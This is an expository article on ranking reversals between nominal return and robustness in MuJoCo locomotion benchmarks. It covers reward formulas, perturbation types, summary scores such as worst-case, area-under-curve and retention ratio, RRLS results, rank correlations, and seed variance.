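# Ranking reversals between benchmark return and robustness in simulated locomotion

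## What a locomotion benchmark score measures

In simulated locomotion tasks, a program learns to make a robot model hop, walk or run in a physics simulator. The usual method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the program tries out movements and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training produces a policy, a function that turns sensor readings into motor commands. An algorithm is the training procedure, and because training involves chance, one algorithm produces a different policy for each random seed. The return is the total reward a policy collects in one attempt, or episode. Researchers commonly rank algorithms by nominal return, the average return in the unmodified simulator used for training.

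The policy with the highest return may fall behind a slower one when the simulator is changed to make the robot heavier, the floor more slippery or the sensors noisier. How much this matters depends on what the return measures.

### The tasks

The best-known tasks run on MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), an open-source physics engine. They come with Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement learning test problems maintained by the nonprofit Farama Foundation. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* says that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them, and that the robot models date from about 2012 and do not resemble actual robots. The figures below come from the foundation's pages on the five tasks that involve running, hopping or walking on legs: *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid*.

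| Task | Robot | Motor commands | Sensor readings | Full episode (1,000 steps) | Main reason for an early end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | flat runner, one front and one back leg | 6 | 17 | 50 s | none |
| Hopper | flat, one leg | 3 | 11 | 8 s | torso below 0.7 m or tilted more than 0.2 radians |
| Walker2d | flat, two legs | 6 | 17 | 8 s | torso outside 0.8–2.0 m or tilted more than 1 radian |
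| Ant | three-dimensional, four legs | 8 | 105 | 50 s | torso outside 0.2–1.0 m |
| Humanoid | three-dimensional, two legs and two arms | 17 | 348 | 15 s | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m |

In HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the readings are the positions and velocities of the body parts, without the distance travelled. Ant adds 78 numbers for external forces on the body, and Humanoid adds external forces as well as masses, inertias and the forces at the joints. The readings have no noise or delay. Each motor command sets the torque at one joint, and the policy issues new commands 125 times per simulated second in Hopper and 20 times in HalfCheetah. A Hopper policy gets no readings of the body's mass or the floor's friction, but it can do very well without them because both stay constant throughout training.

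### How the reward adds up

In HalfCheetah the reward for one step is

reward = dx/dt − 0.1 × ‖a‖²

Here dx is the distance that the robot moved forward, dt is the length of a step (0.05 seconds), and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the six motor commands. The first term is forward speed in metres per second, and it has no cap. The second is a small penalty for effort. Each command lies between −1 and 1, so the penalty cannot exceed 0.6 per step or 600 per episode. A return of 10,000 therefore means an average speed between 10 and 10.6 metres per second, or at least 500 metres in 50 seconds. The episode never ends early, so a policy that tips the robot over still earns reward as long as it moves forward.

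Hopper has one more term:

reward = 1 + dx/dt − 0.001 × ‖a‖²

The 1 is a bonus for each step on which the robot is still upright. A fall ends the episode, so the policy receives no reward for the remaining steps. A policy that stands still for the full 1,000 steps scores about 1,000. One that hops at 3 metres per second and falls after 500 steps scores about 2,000, as does one that moves at 1 metre per second and stays upright to the end. Torque has little effect on the score, since applying full torque at every joint for the whole episode subtracts only 3 points. Gymnasium lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for Hopper, which corresponds to an average speed of 2.8 metres per second over a full episode without a fall.

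Walker2d uses Hopper's formula with looser limits on posture. Ant has the same bonus of 1 per step, a larger penalty for effort (weight 0.5) and an added penalty for hard contacts. In Humanoid the bonus is 5 per step and each metre per second of speed adds 1.25, so a policy that only stands upright receives 5,000 before penalties. In HalfCheetah a policy has to average at least 5 metres per second to reach 5,000. Returns are therefore not comparable across tasks, and a return that looks respectable on Humanoid may involve no locomotion.

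When two policies both stay upright, most of the difference between their scores is speed. In HalfCheetah, a gap of 1,000 points corresponds to roughly one extra metre per second. None of the formulas has a term for recovering from a stumble or coping with a different floor, so these abilities raise the score only if the nominal episode requires them, which it rarely does. The formulas also do not distinguish sound running from simulator exploitation, the use of errors in the simulated physics that no physical robot could copy.

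### Training and testing in one simulator

Masses, friction, gravity, motor strength, the contact model and the time step stay the same throughout training and testing. According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page, the randomness in these tasks is in the starting state, where the simulator adds a little noise to a fixed posture. In Hopper, that noise shifts each position and velocity by at most 0.005. The noise in HalfCheetah is larger, with shifts of up to 0.1 in position and a standard deviation of 0.1 in velocity.

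A benchmark's physics can change between versions. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, while version 5 sets both to 1.9. Training a policy in version 4 and testing it in version 5 therefore changes the right foot's friction, which is the kind of change researchers make deliberately to test robustness.

A locomotion benchmark score often comes from training episodes, with no separate test. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared variants of their algorithm on seven MuJoCo tasks with three seeds each, and scored every run by the average total reward of its last 100 episodes. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described scoring by training performance as common practice and pointed out that it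 assumes the training simulator is identical to the world where the policy will have to work.

Scoring algorithms in a fixed environment is a defensible way to compare optimisers, because finding out which one reaches a high return in a million steps requires giving them all the same problem. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes roughly the right distinction. A fixed environment tests how well an algorithm can optimise a policy there, but not whether what it learned carries over to circumstances it has not met. Problems arise when readers treat the score as a measure of generalisation.

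### The algorithms

Six algorithms recur in these comparisons. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which limits how much the policy changes at each update. It maximises an estimate of the improvement while capping the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones. Its 2017 successor, PPO (proximal policy optimization), is a simpler method designed to limit policy changes. PPO's objective stops rewarding changes to an action's probability once the action is about 20% more or less likely than under the old policy, which removes the incentive for large changes.

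DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), from *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), trains an actor network that outputs a deterministic command for each joint and a critic network that estimates the return that will follow. DDPG can reuse old experience, whereas TRPO and PPO collect new data for every update. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) corrects DDPG's overestimation of returns by training two critics, using the lower estimate and updating the actor less often. SAC (soft actor-critic) also has two critics but adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's actions, so that training does not settle too early on one way of moving. TD-MPC2 learns a compressed model of the robot's dynamics and uses it to plan a short way ahead before each command.

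The Farama Foundation wrote in its announcement of version 5 that TD3 and SAC have solved even the most complex MuJoCo tasks. When all the algorithms on a leaderboard can make the robot run, their ranking mostly reflects how fast it runs.

### The kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change that the tester makes after training, without changing the policy. Common perturbations include changes to physical parameters (the mass or size of body parts, friction, gravity, or motor strength), brief pushes to the body, noise, and delay. Noise alters the sensor readings the policy receives or the motor commands it outputs. Delay makes the readings and commands late without altering them, so the robot carries out a command that the policy computed some steps earlier. A delay of one step is 8 milliseconds in Hopper and 50 in HalfCheetah.

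How long a disturbance lasts also matters. Zhao and colleagues separate noise that the simulator redraws at every step from shifts that hold for a whole trial, such as a heavier body. A policy may withstand the noise because the errors partly cancel out, while a constant shift pushes in the same direction at every step.

Severity measures how far a perturbation departs from the nominal setting, and perturbed return is the average return under a given perturbation at a given severity. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) cover all five kinds of perturbation in *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, they multiply gravity, the robot's morphology or its motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1 at the mildest level and by 0.6 or 1.4 at the harshest. Other work covers fewer kinds. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance,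 uses sensor noise, motor noise and changed physics on Hopper, Humanoid, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

Robustness is how well a policy performs across a stated set of perturbations, so calling a policy robust means little unless the perturbations are named. Chen and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods depended on the task and the specific perturbation. The ranking also depends on the summary score used to combine many test results into one number.

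### When the order flips

A ranking reversal occurs when one algorithm or policy has a higher nominal return than another but a lower perturbed return. This is a stronger claim than saying that perturbation lowers return, which it nearly always does. Zhao and colleagues added noise to the motor commands of PPO policies that had trained on Walker2d without noise. Average return fell from 3,679 with no noise to 2,096 at a noise scale of 0.2 and 920 at 0.4, a loss of three quarters. These figures alone don't show whether the ranking changed, because a competing policy might have lost as much or more.

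In an invented example, policy A earns 5000 − 3000s and policy B earns 4000 − 1000s, where s is a severity from 0 to 1.

| Severity s | Return of A | Return of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 4,000 | A |
| 0.25 | 4,250 | 3,750 | A |
| 0.5 | 3,500 | 3,500 | tie |
| 0.75 | 2,750 | 3,250 | B |
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 | B |

Both policies lose return from the start, and A loses it three times as fast. At s = 0.25, A has kept 85% of its nominal return and B has kept 94%. B is more robust by percentage of return kept, but A is still ahead by 500 points and is the better choice at that severity. The ranking reverses only beyond s = 0.5, where the difference in slopes, 2,000, times s equals A's nominal lead of 1,000. A larger lead would move the crossing to a higher severity. If B had started from 2,000 with the same slope, the lines would cross at s = 1.5, and in a test that stopped at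 s = 1, A would lose 60% of its return and still rank first.

Measured curves can be nonlinear. In Hopper, a small extra disturbance can turn a wobble into a fall, which ends the episode. Return may therefore hold steady as severity increases and then drop sharply. Two such curves can cross more than once, or between two tested severities.

A reversal can occur between two algorithms or between two policies trained by the same algorithm. A reversal between algorithms concerns averages over many seeds and affects which training procedure to use, while a reversal between policies concerns two seeds and affects which finished policy to keep. Either can occur without the other. Suppose that A and B came from the same algorithm, whose average return is then 4500 − 2000s, and that a competing algorithm averages 4300 − 2000s. The first algorithm leads by 200 points at every severity, but its two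 policies swap ranks at s = 0.5. Someone who expects severities above 0.5 would be right to choose the first algorithm but wrong to keep the policy with the best nominal return.

The pair can also be two checkpoints of one policy, saved at different points in a single training run. Zhao and colleagues followed a PPO run on Walker2d and plotted the training return alongside a test score that adds up returns over a range of perturbation severities. The two curves rose together, then diverged, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. This result covers one algorithm on one task, so it does not show how common the pattern is. But whenever nominal return is still rising while perturbed return falls, the later checkpoint has the higher benchmark score even though the earlier one is the better choice for a changed robot.

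## Choosing the disturbance, its size and the summary score

In the invented example, policy A leads below a severity of 0.5 and policy B leads above it. If each curve is reduced to a single robustness score by averaging, the choice of maximum severity can determine which policy ranks higher. Over severities from 0 to 0.5, A averages a return of 4,250 and B averages 3,750. From 0 to 1 they tie at 3,500, and from 0 to 1.5 B leads by 3,250 to 2,750.

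### The disturbance and its size

The kind of disturbance tested can also change which algorithm performs best. Chen and colleagues ran 22 test settings on Hopper, including motors at 80% strength, 60-newton pushes to the torso, noisy sensor readings and a one-step delay. Among the methods that learn by interacting with the simulator, DR-SAC, a version of SAC trained with randomly varied physics, led under changed physics and delayed commands. ATLA-SA-PPO, a version of PPO trained against an adversary that falsifies its sensor readings, led when the test altered the readings or the motor commands. Methods did not reliably do best under the disturbances they were designed for.

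Even two tests that vary the same quantity may cover mostly different values. An uncertainty set is the range of simulator settings over which a test defines robustness. *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), varies the mass of Hopper's torso from 0.03 to 0.85 times its nominal value, along with the mass of its thigh and the friction of the floor. In one of their tests, Chen and colleagues scale the masses of Hopper's parts by 0.81 to 1.17, a range they took from work on a physical humanoid. For the torso, the two ranges overlap only between 0.81 and 0.85. The RRLS range excludes the torso's nominal mass, so a score over it is a poor measure of robustness to small departures from the nominal robot. The suite's set for Ant is more extreme, as the front left leg can weigh 75 times its nominal mass.

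The severity of the disturbance affects how far one method leads another, as well as which one leads. Across all their tasks, Chen and colleagues found that methods designed for robustness beat standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest of four severity levels and by 5.1 at the harshest, on a scale where 100 is a fixed reference score for each task. Testing only the mildest level would therefore have shown about twice the advantage found at the harshest.

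### Six summary scores

In the formulas below, R is the return of one episode, J(e) is the average of R in simulator setting e, and J(s) is the average of R at severity s. J(0) is therefore the nominal return.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed return | J(s) | What does the policy earn under this particular change? |
| Average over a set | (1/n) × Σ J(eᵢ) | What does it earn if all n settings are equally likely? |
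| Worst-case return | min J(eᵢ) | What does it earn in the least favourable setting? |
| Area under the return-severity curve | ∫ J(s) ds / (s_max − s_min) | What does it earn across a whole range of severities? |
| Retention ratio | J(s) / J(0) | What share of its own nominal return does it keep? |
| Lower confidence bound | mean(R) − α × spread(R) | What does it earn after a deduction for inconsistency? |

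Perturbed return at one severity is enough when the tester knows the change in advance, such as a payload of known weight. The other scores are for cases where the change is uncertain.

An average depends on which settings the tester includes and how much each one counts. At severities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, A and B both average 3,500. Leaving out the nominal setting puts B ahead by 3,375 to 3,125, because A's advantage was greatest there. Changing the weights can also change the ranking. *RORL* (2022), which introduces a method for learning from fixed data, reports both a plain average over attack sizes and one that gives large attacks more weight. Chen and colleagues average first within each kind of change, then within each task and finally across tasks, so a task with many test settings does not dominate the result.

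The area under the curve corrects for uneven spacing between severities. Suppose a tester tries severities of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The plain average favours A, at 4,025 to B's 3,675, because three of the four tests are mild. The area under straight lines joining the same points is 3,500 for both policies. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) proposed this score, called Robust-AUC, because the field had no standard measure of robustness. Robust-AUC replaces the mean return at each setting with the 10% quantile, the level that 90% of episodes exceed, so it also takes account of bad episodes.

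Worst-case return suits a user who cannot predict the setting and cannot tolerate failure in any of them, but it ignores performance outside the worst setting. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when a worst-case score is taken over several tasks, improving an algorithm on its weakest task raises the score substantially, while a small improvement on another task has no effect. The score also depends heavily on the range of settings the tester chooses, because adding a setting can lower the minimum but never raise it.

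Taking a minimum also exaggerates chance variation. If a policy earns the same expected return in 1,000 settings, and each measured average has a standard error of 100 points, the lowest average will typically fall about 320 points below the true value by chance. This shortfall is larger for a policy whose episodes vary more, even if no setting is harder for it than another.

Two less drastic versions of the worst-case score keep more information. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) varies two physical parameters on a grid centred on the nominal setting, then takes the lowest average return at each distance from the centre. The resulting worst-case curve shows how far the parameters can move from their nominal values before the policy fails. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the average return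 of the worst 10% of episodes, which emphasises failures but does not depend on a single setting.

### How the retention ratio misleads

Suppose one Hopper policy stands still and earns 1,000 both before and after a perturbation, while another runs and its return falls from 5,000 to 3,000. The retention ratio is 100% for the standing policy and 60% for the runner, so it ranks the standing policy first, even though the runner still earns three times as much. The 5,000 is deliberately high (Chen and colleagues use an expert reference of 3,234 for Hopper), but the same thing happens whenever a weak policy has little return to lose.

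*AgentComm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of robots with poor communication links, scores methods by one minus the retention ratio and argues that this allows a fair comparison between methods with different baselines. Of the two Hoppers, the one standing still would score a 0% drop and the runner a 40% drop. The runner is still ahead after the perturbation because it started with a higher return, but dividing by nominal return removes that lead from the comparison.

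The ratio also becomes unstable when nominal return is close to zero. A policy that goes from 10 to 30 points has a retention ratio of 300%, and a negative nominal return can make an improvement look like a loss. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026), a study of how training protocols affect the choice of robot bodies, treats one set of its retention figures as only diagnostic, because the returns in the denominator approach zero.

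Subtracting a baseline is a partial remedy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) subtracts a random policy's score from each return before calculating the relative change. This helps when much of the return comes from points that any policy would collect, but it doesn't help with the two Hoppers. A random policy earns about −20 on the nominal task, and if it earns the same after the perturbation, the ratios become 1,020/1,020 and 3,020/5,020, which are still 100% and 60%. The retention ratio is useful for describing how one policy deteriorates or comparing policies with similar nominal returns. In other cases, papers need to report the perturbed return alongside it.

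### Putting a price on inconsistency

Two policies with the same average return may differ in how much they vary from one episode to the next. Flageat, Lim and Cully, in *Beyond Expected Return* (2024), recommend a lower confidence bound, the last score in the table. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = median of |Rᵢ − median(R)|

Half the episodes have returns within one median absolute deviation (MAD) of the median return. The user chooses α, the number of points of average return worth giving up to reduce the MAD by one point. When α = 0, the score is the average return.

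They compared SAC and TD3 with two evolution strategies, which make random changes to a policy's parameters and move towards the changes that earn more. One of these, R-ES, also favours policies with consistent returns. Each policy ran for 256 episodes in Brax, another physics simulator, and each algorithm had ten seeds. On Ant with noise in the starting state, the order changed with α:

| Algorithm | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 2,000 |
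|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 3,646 |
| ES | 5,306 | 4,627 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 4,865 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 2,394 |

SAC drops from first place to third, although its MAD was only 1.7 points, against 0.1 for R-ES. Choosing R-ES means giving up about 2,100 points of average return to reduce typical variation by 1.6 points. By a rough calculation from the table, R-ES would overtake SAC at an α of about 1,300, far above what most users would choose. With noise in the motor commands, SAC's MAD was much larger, at 119 points, and R-ES would overtake it at an α of about 17.

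MAD is also insensitive to rare, severe failures. A Hopper policy that earned 3,500 in 85 of 100 episodes and fell early in the other 15, earning 500 each time, would have a median of 3,500 and a MAD of 0, so the lower confidence bound would deduct nothing for the falls. Its standard deviation would be 1,071. Flageat and colleagues illustrate their argument with a cooking robot that burns the eggs 15% of the time, which would also have little effect on MAD. For tasks in which falls are rare but serious, the standard deviation or the average of the worst 10% of episodes is a better choice.

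These experiments used the same noise in training and testing, so they measured consistency under training conditions. The formula would measure robustness if it were applied to returns from a perturbed simulator.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of methods is concordant if both rankings put them in the same order and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. For n methods without ties, with C concordant pairs and D discordant ones,

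τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Spearman's rho uses the distance each method moves. If dᵢ is the difference between method i's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Tau counts each discordant pair equally, while a single large change in rank has more effect on rho because rho squares the rank differences.

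Neither gives special weight to first place. With five methods, swapping the top two lowers tau from 1 to 0.8, and so does swapping the bottom two. The top method can therefore change even when the correlation is high. A high correlation is also weak evidence of agreement when there are few methods. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, 14 have a tau of at least 0.6 with any given ranking, so a random order would reach that level about 12% of the time.

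### What happened in RRLS

Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods, all built on TD3 with the same network architecture:

- TD3 itself, which trains only in the nominal simulator.
- Domain randomization (DR), which trains in simulators with randomly chosen parameters.
- M2TD3, or max-min TD3, which trains against an adversary that chooses the simulator's parameters.
- RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), which trains against an adversary that disturbs the robot's motion.
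- NR-MDP (noisy-action robust Markov decision process), which trains against an adversary that interferes with the motor commands.

The tasks were Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and HumanoidStandup, in which a humanoid has to get up from the floor. Each method trained for five million steps with ten seeds. The researchers tested on the suite's hardest uncertainty sets, which vary three parameters at once. In Ant these are the masses of the torso and two front legs, and in HumanoidStandup the masses of the torso, one foot and one thigh. The other three tasks vary floor friction and the masses of the torso and a thigh. The suite's default grid divides each parameter's range into ten, giving 1,000 simulators per task, and every policy ran for five episodes in each simulator.

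To combine tasks with different reward scales, the researchers converted each score v into

(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

TD3 scores 0 by construction. M2TD3 scores 1 on every task because it beat TD3 on all of them. A score of 0.5 means that a method achieved half of M2TD3's improvement over TD3. These are the averages over the five tasks, with the reported spread:

| Method | Worst-case score | Average-case score |
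|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.0 ± 1.01 | 1.0 ± 0.59 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.3 ± 0.71 |
| TD3 | 0 ± 0.6 | 0 ± 0.68 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

M2TD3 has the best worst-case score, and domain randomization has the best average score. Two of the ten pairs of methods are discordant: M2TD3 with domain randomization, and RARL with TD3. Tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Four methods move by one place each, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Both correlations are fairly high, but the choice of column still changes which method ranks as the most robust.

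Both columns contain scores under perturbation, from the same policies in the same simulators, so the reversal comes from the choice of summary score and not from nominal return. The training objectives probably explain it. M2TD3 trains to improve its worst case and domain randomization to improve its average over the set, and each method leads on the score closest to its own objective. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* found a similar pattern when it scored the same methods in three ways. Domain randomization had the best average return among the existing methods in most tasks, which the paper attributes to its optimising that average directly.

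The unnormalised returns show how far the pattern holds in each task:

| Task | Order by worst-case return | Order by average return | τ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | M2TD3 2,323; RARL 960; DR 20; TD3 −124; NR-MDP −745 | DR 7,501; M2TD3 5,577; RARL 4,651; NR-MDP 4,198; TD3 2,600 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| HalfCheetah | DR 2,211; M2TD3 2,032; RARL −212; TD3 −546; NR-MDP −819 | DR 6,170; M2TD3 4,001; TD3 2,351; NR-MDP 1,389; RARL 207 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
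| Hopper | M2TD3 274; DR 245; RARL 170; TD3 69; NR-MDP 6 | DR 1,688; M2TD3 1,193; TD3 733; NR-MDP 340; RARL 276 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| HumanoidStandup | M2TD3 71,901; RARL 67,822; DR 64,887; TD3 64,577; NR-MDP 48,318 | DR 110,940; M2TD3 109,598; RARL 104,765; TD3 100,533; NR-MDP 92,972 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Walker | M2TD3 2,214; DR 1,318; RARL 360; TD3 114; NR-MDP 16 | DR 4,611; M2TD3 4,311; TD3 2,965; RARL 2,493; NR-MDP 1,501 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

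The top-ranked method changes between the two scores on four of the five tasks. On HalfCheetah, domain randomization is first on both. The original paper's tables are more reliable than its text, which reverses the worst-case comparison of RARL with domain randomization. In the tables, domain randomization is ahead on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, and RARL is ahead on the other two tasks.

The results vary so much between seeds that the change of leader is clear on both scores only on Ant. There, M2TD3 leads domain randomization by 2,303 points in the worst case, with standard deviations of 649 and 395, and domain randomization's lead on the average is equally clear. On Hopper, domain randomization's average-case lead is convincing, but M2TD3 leads by only 29 points in the worst case, with standard deviations above 130 for both methods. On HumanoidStandup, the worst-case gap is about 7,000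 points and the standard deviations are 24,000 and 30,000. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that the variance in many of their environments is too high to support statistical conclusions.

The method with the best worst-case score can also perform poorly in absolute terms. M2TD3 scored 274 in its least favourable Hopper simulator. Since Hopper gives a bonus for each upright step, this score implies that the robot typically fell within about 2.2 seconds, unless it was drifting backwards. The score is little more than a quarter of what a policy earns by standing still. The other four methods also failed this test, slightly sooner than M2TD3.

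The normalisation affects the ranking too. NR-MDP's worst-case average of −0.58 comes mostly from its score of −2.22 on HumanoidStandup, and without that task it would be about −0.18. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) points out that when researchers average ratios over several tasks, changing the algorithm in the denominator can change the order of the others. In the RRLS figures, for example, if domain randomization replaces M2TD3 as the reference in the worst-case formula, domain randomization scores 1 by construction and RARL averages 3.8. RARL moves from third place to second, although the underlying returns are the same, because domain randomization barely improved on TD3 in Ant and HumanoidStandup, and dividing by those small improvements inflates RARL's scores there.

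Chen and colleagues avoid this by using two fixed reference returns for each task, such as −20 and 3,234 for Hopper, which don't depend on the methods being compared. Adding or removing a method therefore cannot change the order of the others, though the choice of references still determines how much each task counts.

### Deciding before seeing the results

With this many defensible options, a researcher who looks at the results first can usually find a combination that favours their preferred method. It is safest to write down the uncertainty set, the severities, the main score and the normalisation before testing the policies being compared.

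The set of test settings should reflect the intended use. For a physical robot, that means measuring how much its mass, friction, delays and motors vary. Chen and colleagues did this for a two-armed robot and found a delay of 83 milliseconds in its hardware logs. That corresponded to the second of their four severity levels, so the mildest level was easier than the real robot's conditions and the top two were harder. Without a physical robot, the tester can at least include the nominal setting and avoid bodies that nobody would build.

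Severities should cover the region where policies begin to fail. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) used levels ranging from ones where most policies still succeeded to ones where all failed. Finding that range requires some trial runs, which are best done on policies left out of the final comparison. Even spacing makes the curve easier to read, and extra points near a sudden drop help locate a crossing.

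The main score should depend on the consequences of a failure. An operator of a thousand slightly different robots might reasonably choose the average, weighted by how common each variation is. Someone with one expensive robot of uncertain mass has more reason to look at the worst 10% of episodes or the worst setting. In either case, the results should include the nominal return and the full return-severity curve, since a single score doesn't show where two policies' curves cross.

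Other scores are still useful for checking the main one. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how far a policy's own parameters could change before it stopped solving its task, then recalculated the results with different definitions of failure. The Spearman correlation with the original results was at least 0.92, and the same algorithm ranked first under every definition. If changing the score changes which algorithm ranks first, as it did in RRLS, the report should give both rankings and name the score used for each.

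## Making sure the change of rank is not noise or unequal training

Retraining the same algorithms with new seeds can change their ranking, even when the test and score are fixed in advance. An algorithm may therefore lose first place under a perturbation because its lead depended on lucky seeds or because the algorithms were trained unequally.

### How much results vary between seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that seeds alone can produce an apparent difference between algorithms. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (t-test, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that five seeds can mislead, but not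 how often they do. In the same paper, DDPG averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah and PPO 3,043, but with five seeds each, their 95% intervals overlapped.

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) measured the spread with far more runs. It trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 tasks, 11 from Gymnasium and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of MuJoCo tasks. Each run's score was its average return over all of training. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. On a task of swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO runs failed, and the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the failed runs.

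Tanaka and Mahmood also compared four algorithms by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a share of the possible range of scores. Across 21 tasks on which all four made progress, the gap averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for its predecessor, TD-MPC. Training ranged from 500,000 steps for the two TD-MPC methods to 10 million for PPO, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the algorithm. They still show that two runs of one algorithm can easily differ by more than adjacent algorithms on a leaderboard do.

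A small number of seeds can also hide the variation between runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of runs on a simple navigation task. The chance of seeing no failures in ten runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a researcher who saw none would overestimate the average and underestimate the spread. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three seeds were too few to establish the order of the methods. On two of its tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

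The usual formula for the number of seeds each algorithm needs, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the 5% significance level, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that using any other standard deviation gives a meaningless answer. If σ is 670 points, detecting a gap of 500 takes about 28 seeds per algorithm, and a gap of 250 takes about 113. A reversal involves two gaps, one under nominal conditions and one under perturbed conditions. If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting each gap, and the detections are independent, it has a 64% chance of detecting both. The formula assumes the averages are roughly normal, so it underestimates the seeds needed for algorithms that occasionally fail outright.

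### Unstable checkpoints

The return of a single training run can also change sharply from one update to the next. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*. They used deterministic policies and physics and a fixed starting position, so any change in return had to come from the policy's parameters. They took 600 policies trained by TD3, SAC and PPO, with 20 seeds per algorithm and ten checkpoints per seed. From each policy they made 1,000 separate one-step updates, each computed from a different batch of data, and ran every updated policy for 1,000 time steps.

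Many policies had a long tail of poor results, which the researchers measured by counting how often one update cut the return to less than half its most common value. This rate varied widely between policies, reaching roughly 10%, and policies with the same average return could have very different rates. The failures were sudden. On Walker2d, a failing policy collected reward at almost the same rate as a successful one until the robot made a misstep and fell. On HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early, the robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward.

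This affects rankings because many comparisons test only the final checkpoint. Suppose a policy's return is normally 4,000 but drops to 1,500 after one update in ten. With five seeds, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one final checkpoint is bad, and each bad checkpoint lowers the algorithm's average by 500 points. Averaging the returns of several late checkpoints for each seed reduces this noise. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports that for DQN, an algorithm for tasks with discrete actions, scoring only the final checkpoint made returns vary more across seeds.

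A policy that is prone to failure after a parameter update may also have an unstable gait. Rahn and colleagues compared two SAC policies with similar returns on Hopper. The one prone to failure after an update had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, while the other hopped upright. They suggest that the steadier policy might also cope better with unexpected disturbances, but their main experiments changed the policy's parameters, not the robot's physics.

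Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that runs with similar final returns can behave differently and fail in different ways. Their method makes actions more random wherever SAC's two critics disagree, and it roughly halved the variance in return between runs across 18 tasks. The number of seeds a comparison needs therefore depends on the algorithms in it. Comparing perturbed return may also take more seeds than comparing nominal return, so σ needs measuring in both conditions.

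### Ten equally good algorithms

Suppose ten algorithms all have a true average return of 4,000, and each measured average has a standard error of 300. Five seeds would give that standard error if σ were 670. The measured averages differ by chance, and someone has to come first. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent leader scores about

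4,000 + 1.54 × 300 ≈ 4,460

The algorithm in last place scores about 3,540. With fresh seeds, the leader's expected score is 4,000 again, and it has a one in ten chance of coming first. On average, half of the other nine algorithms overtake it, even though no perturbation is applied.

All ten algorithms have the same expected return and the same robustness, but noise in their original scores can make the higher-scoring ones look less robust. If a perturbation lowers every algorithm's return by exactly 1,000 points and the tester measures perturbed return on fresh seeds, the original leader falls from 4,460 to an expected 3,000 and retains 67% of its return. The algorithm that came last falls from 3,540 to an expected 3,000 and retains 85%.

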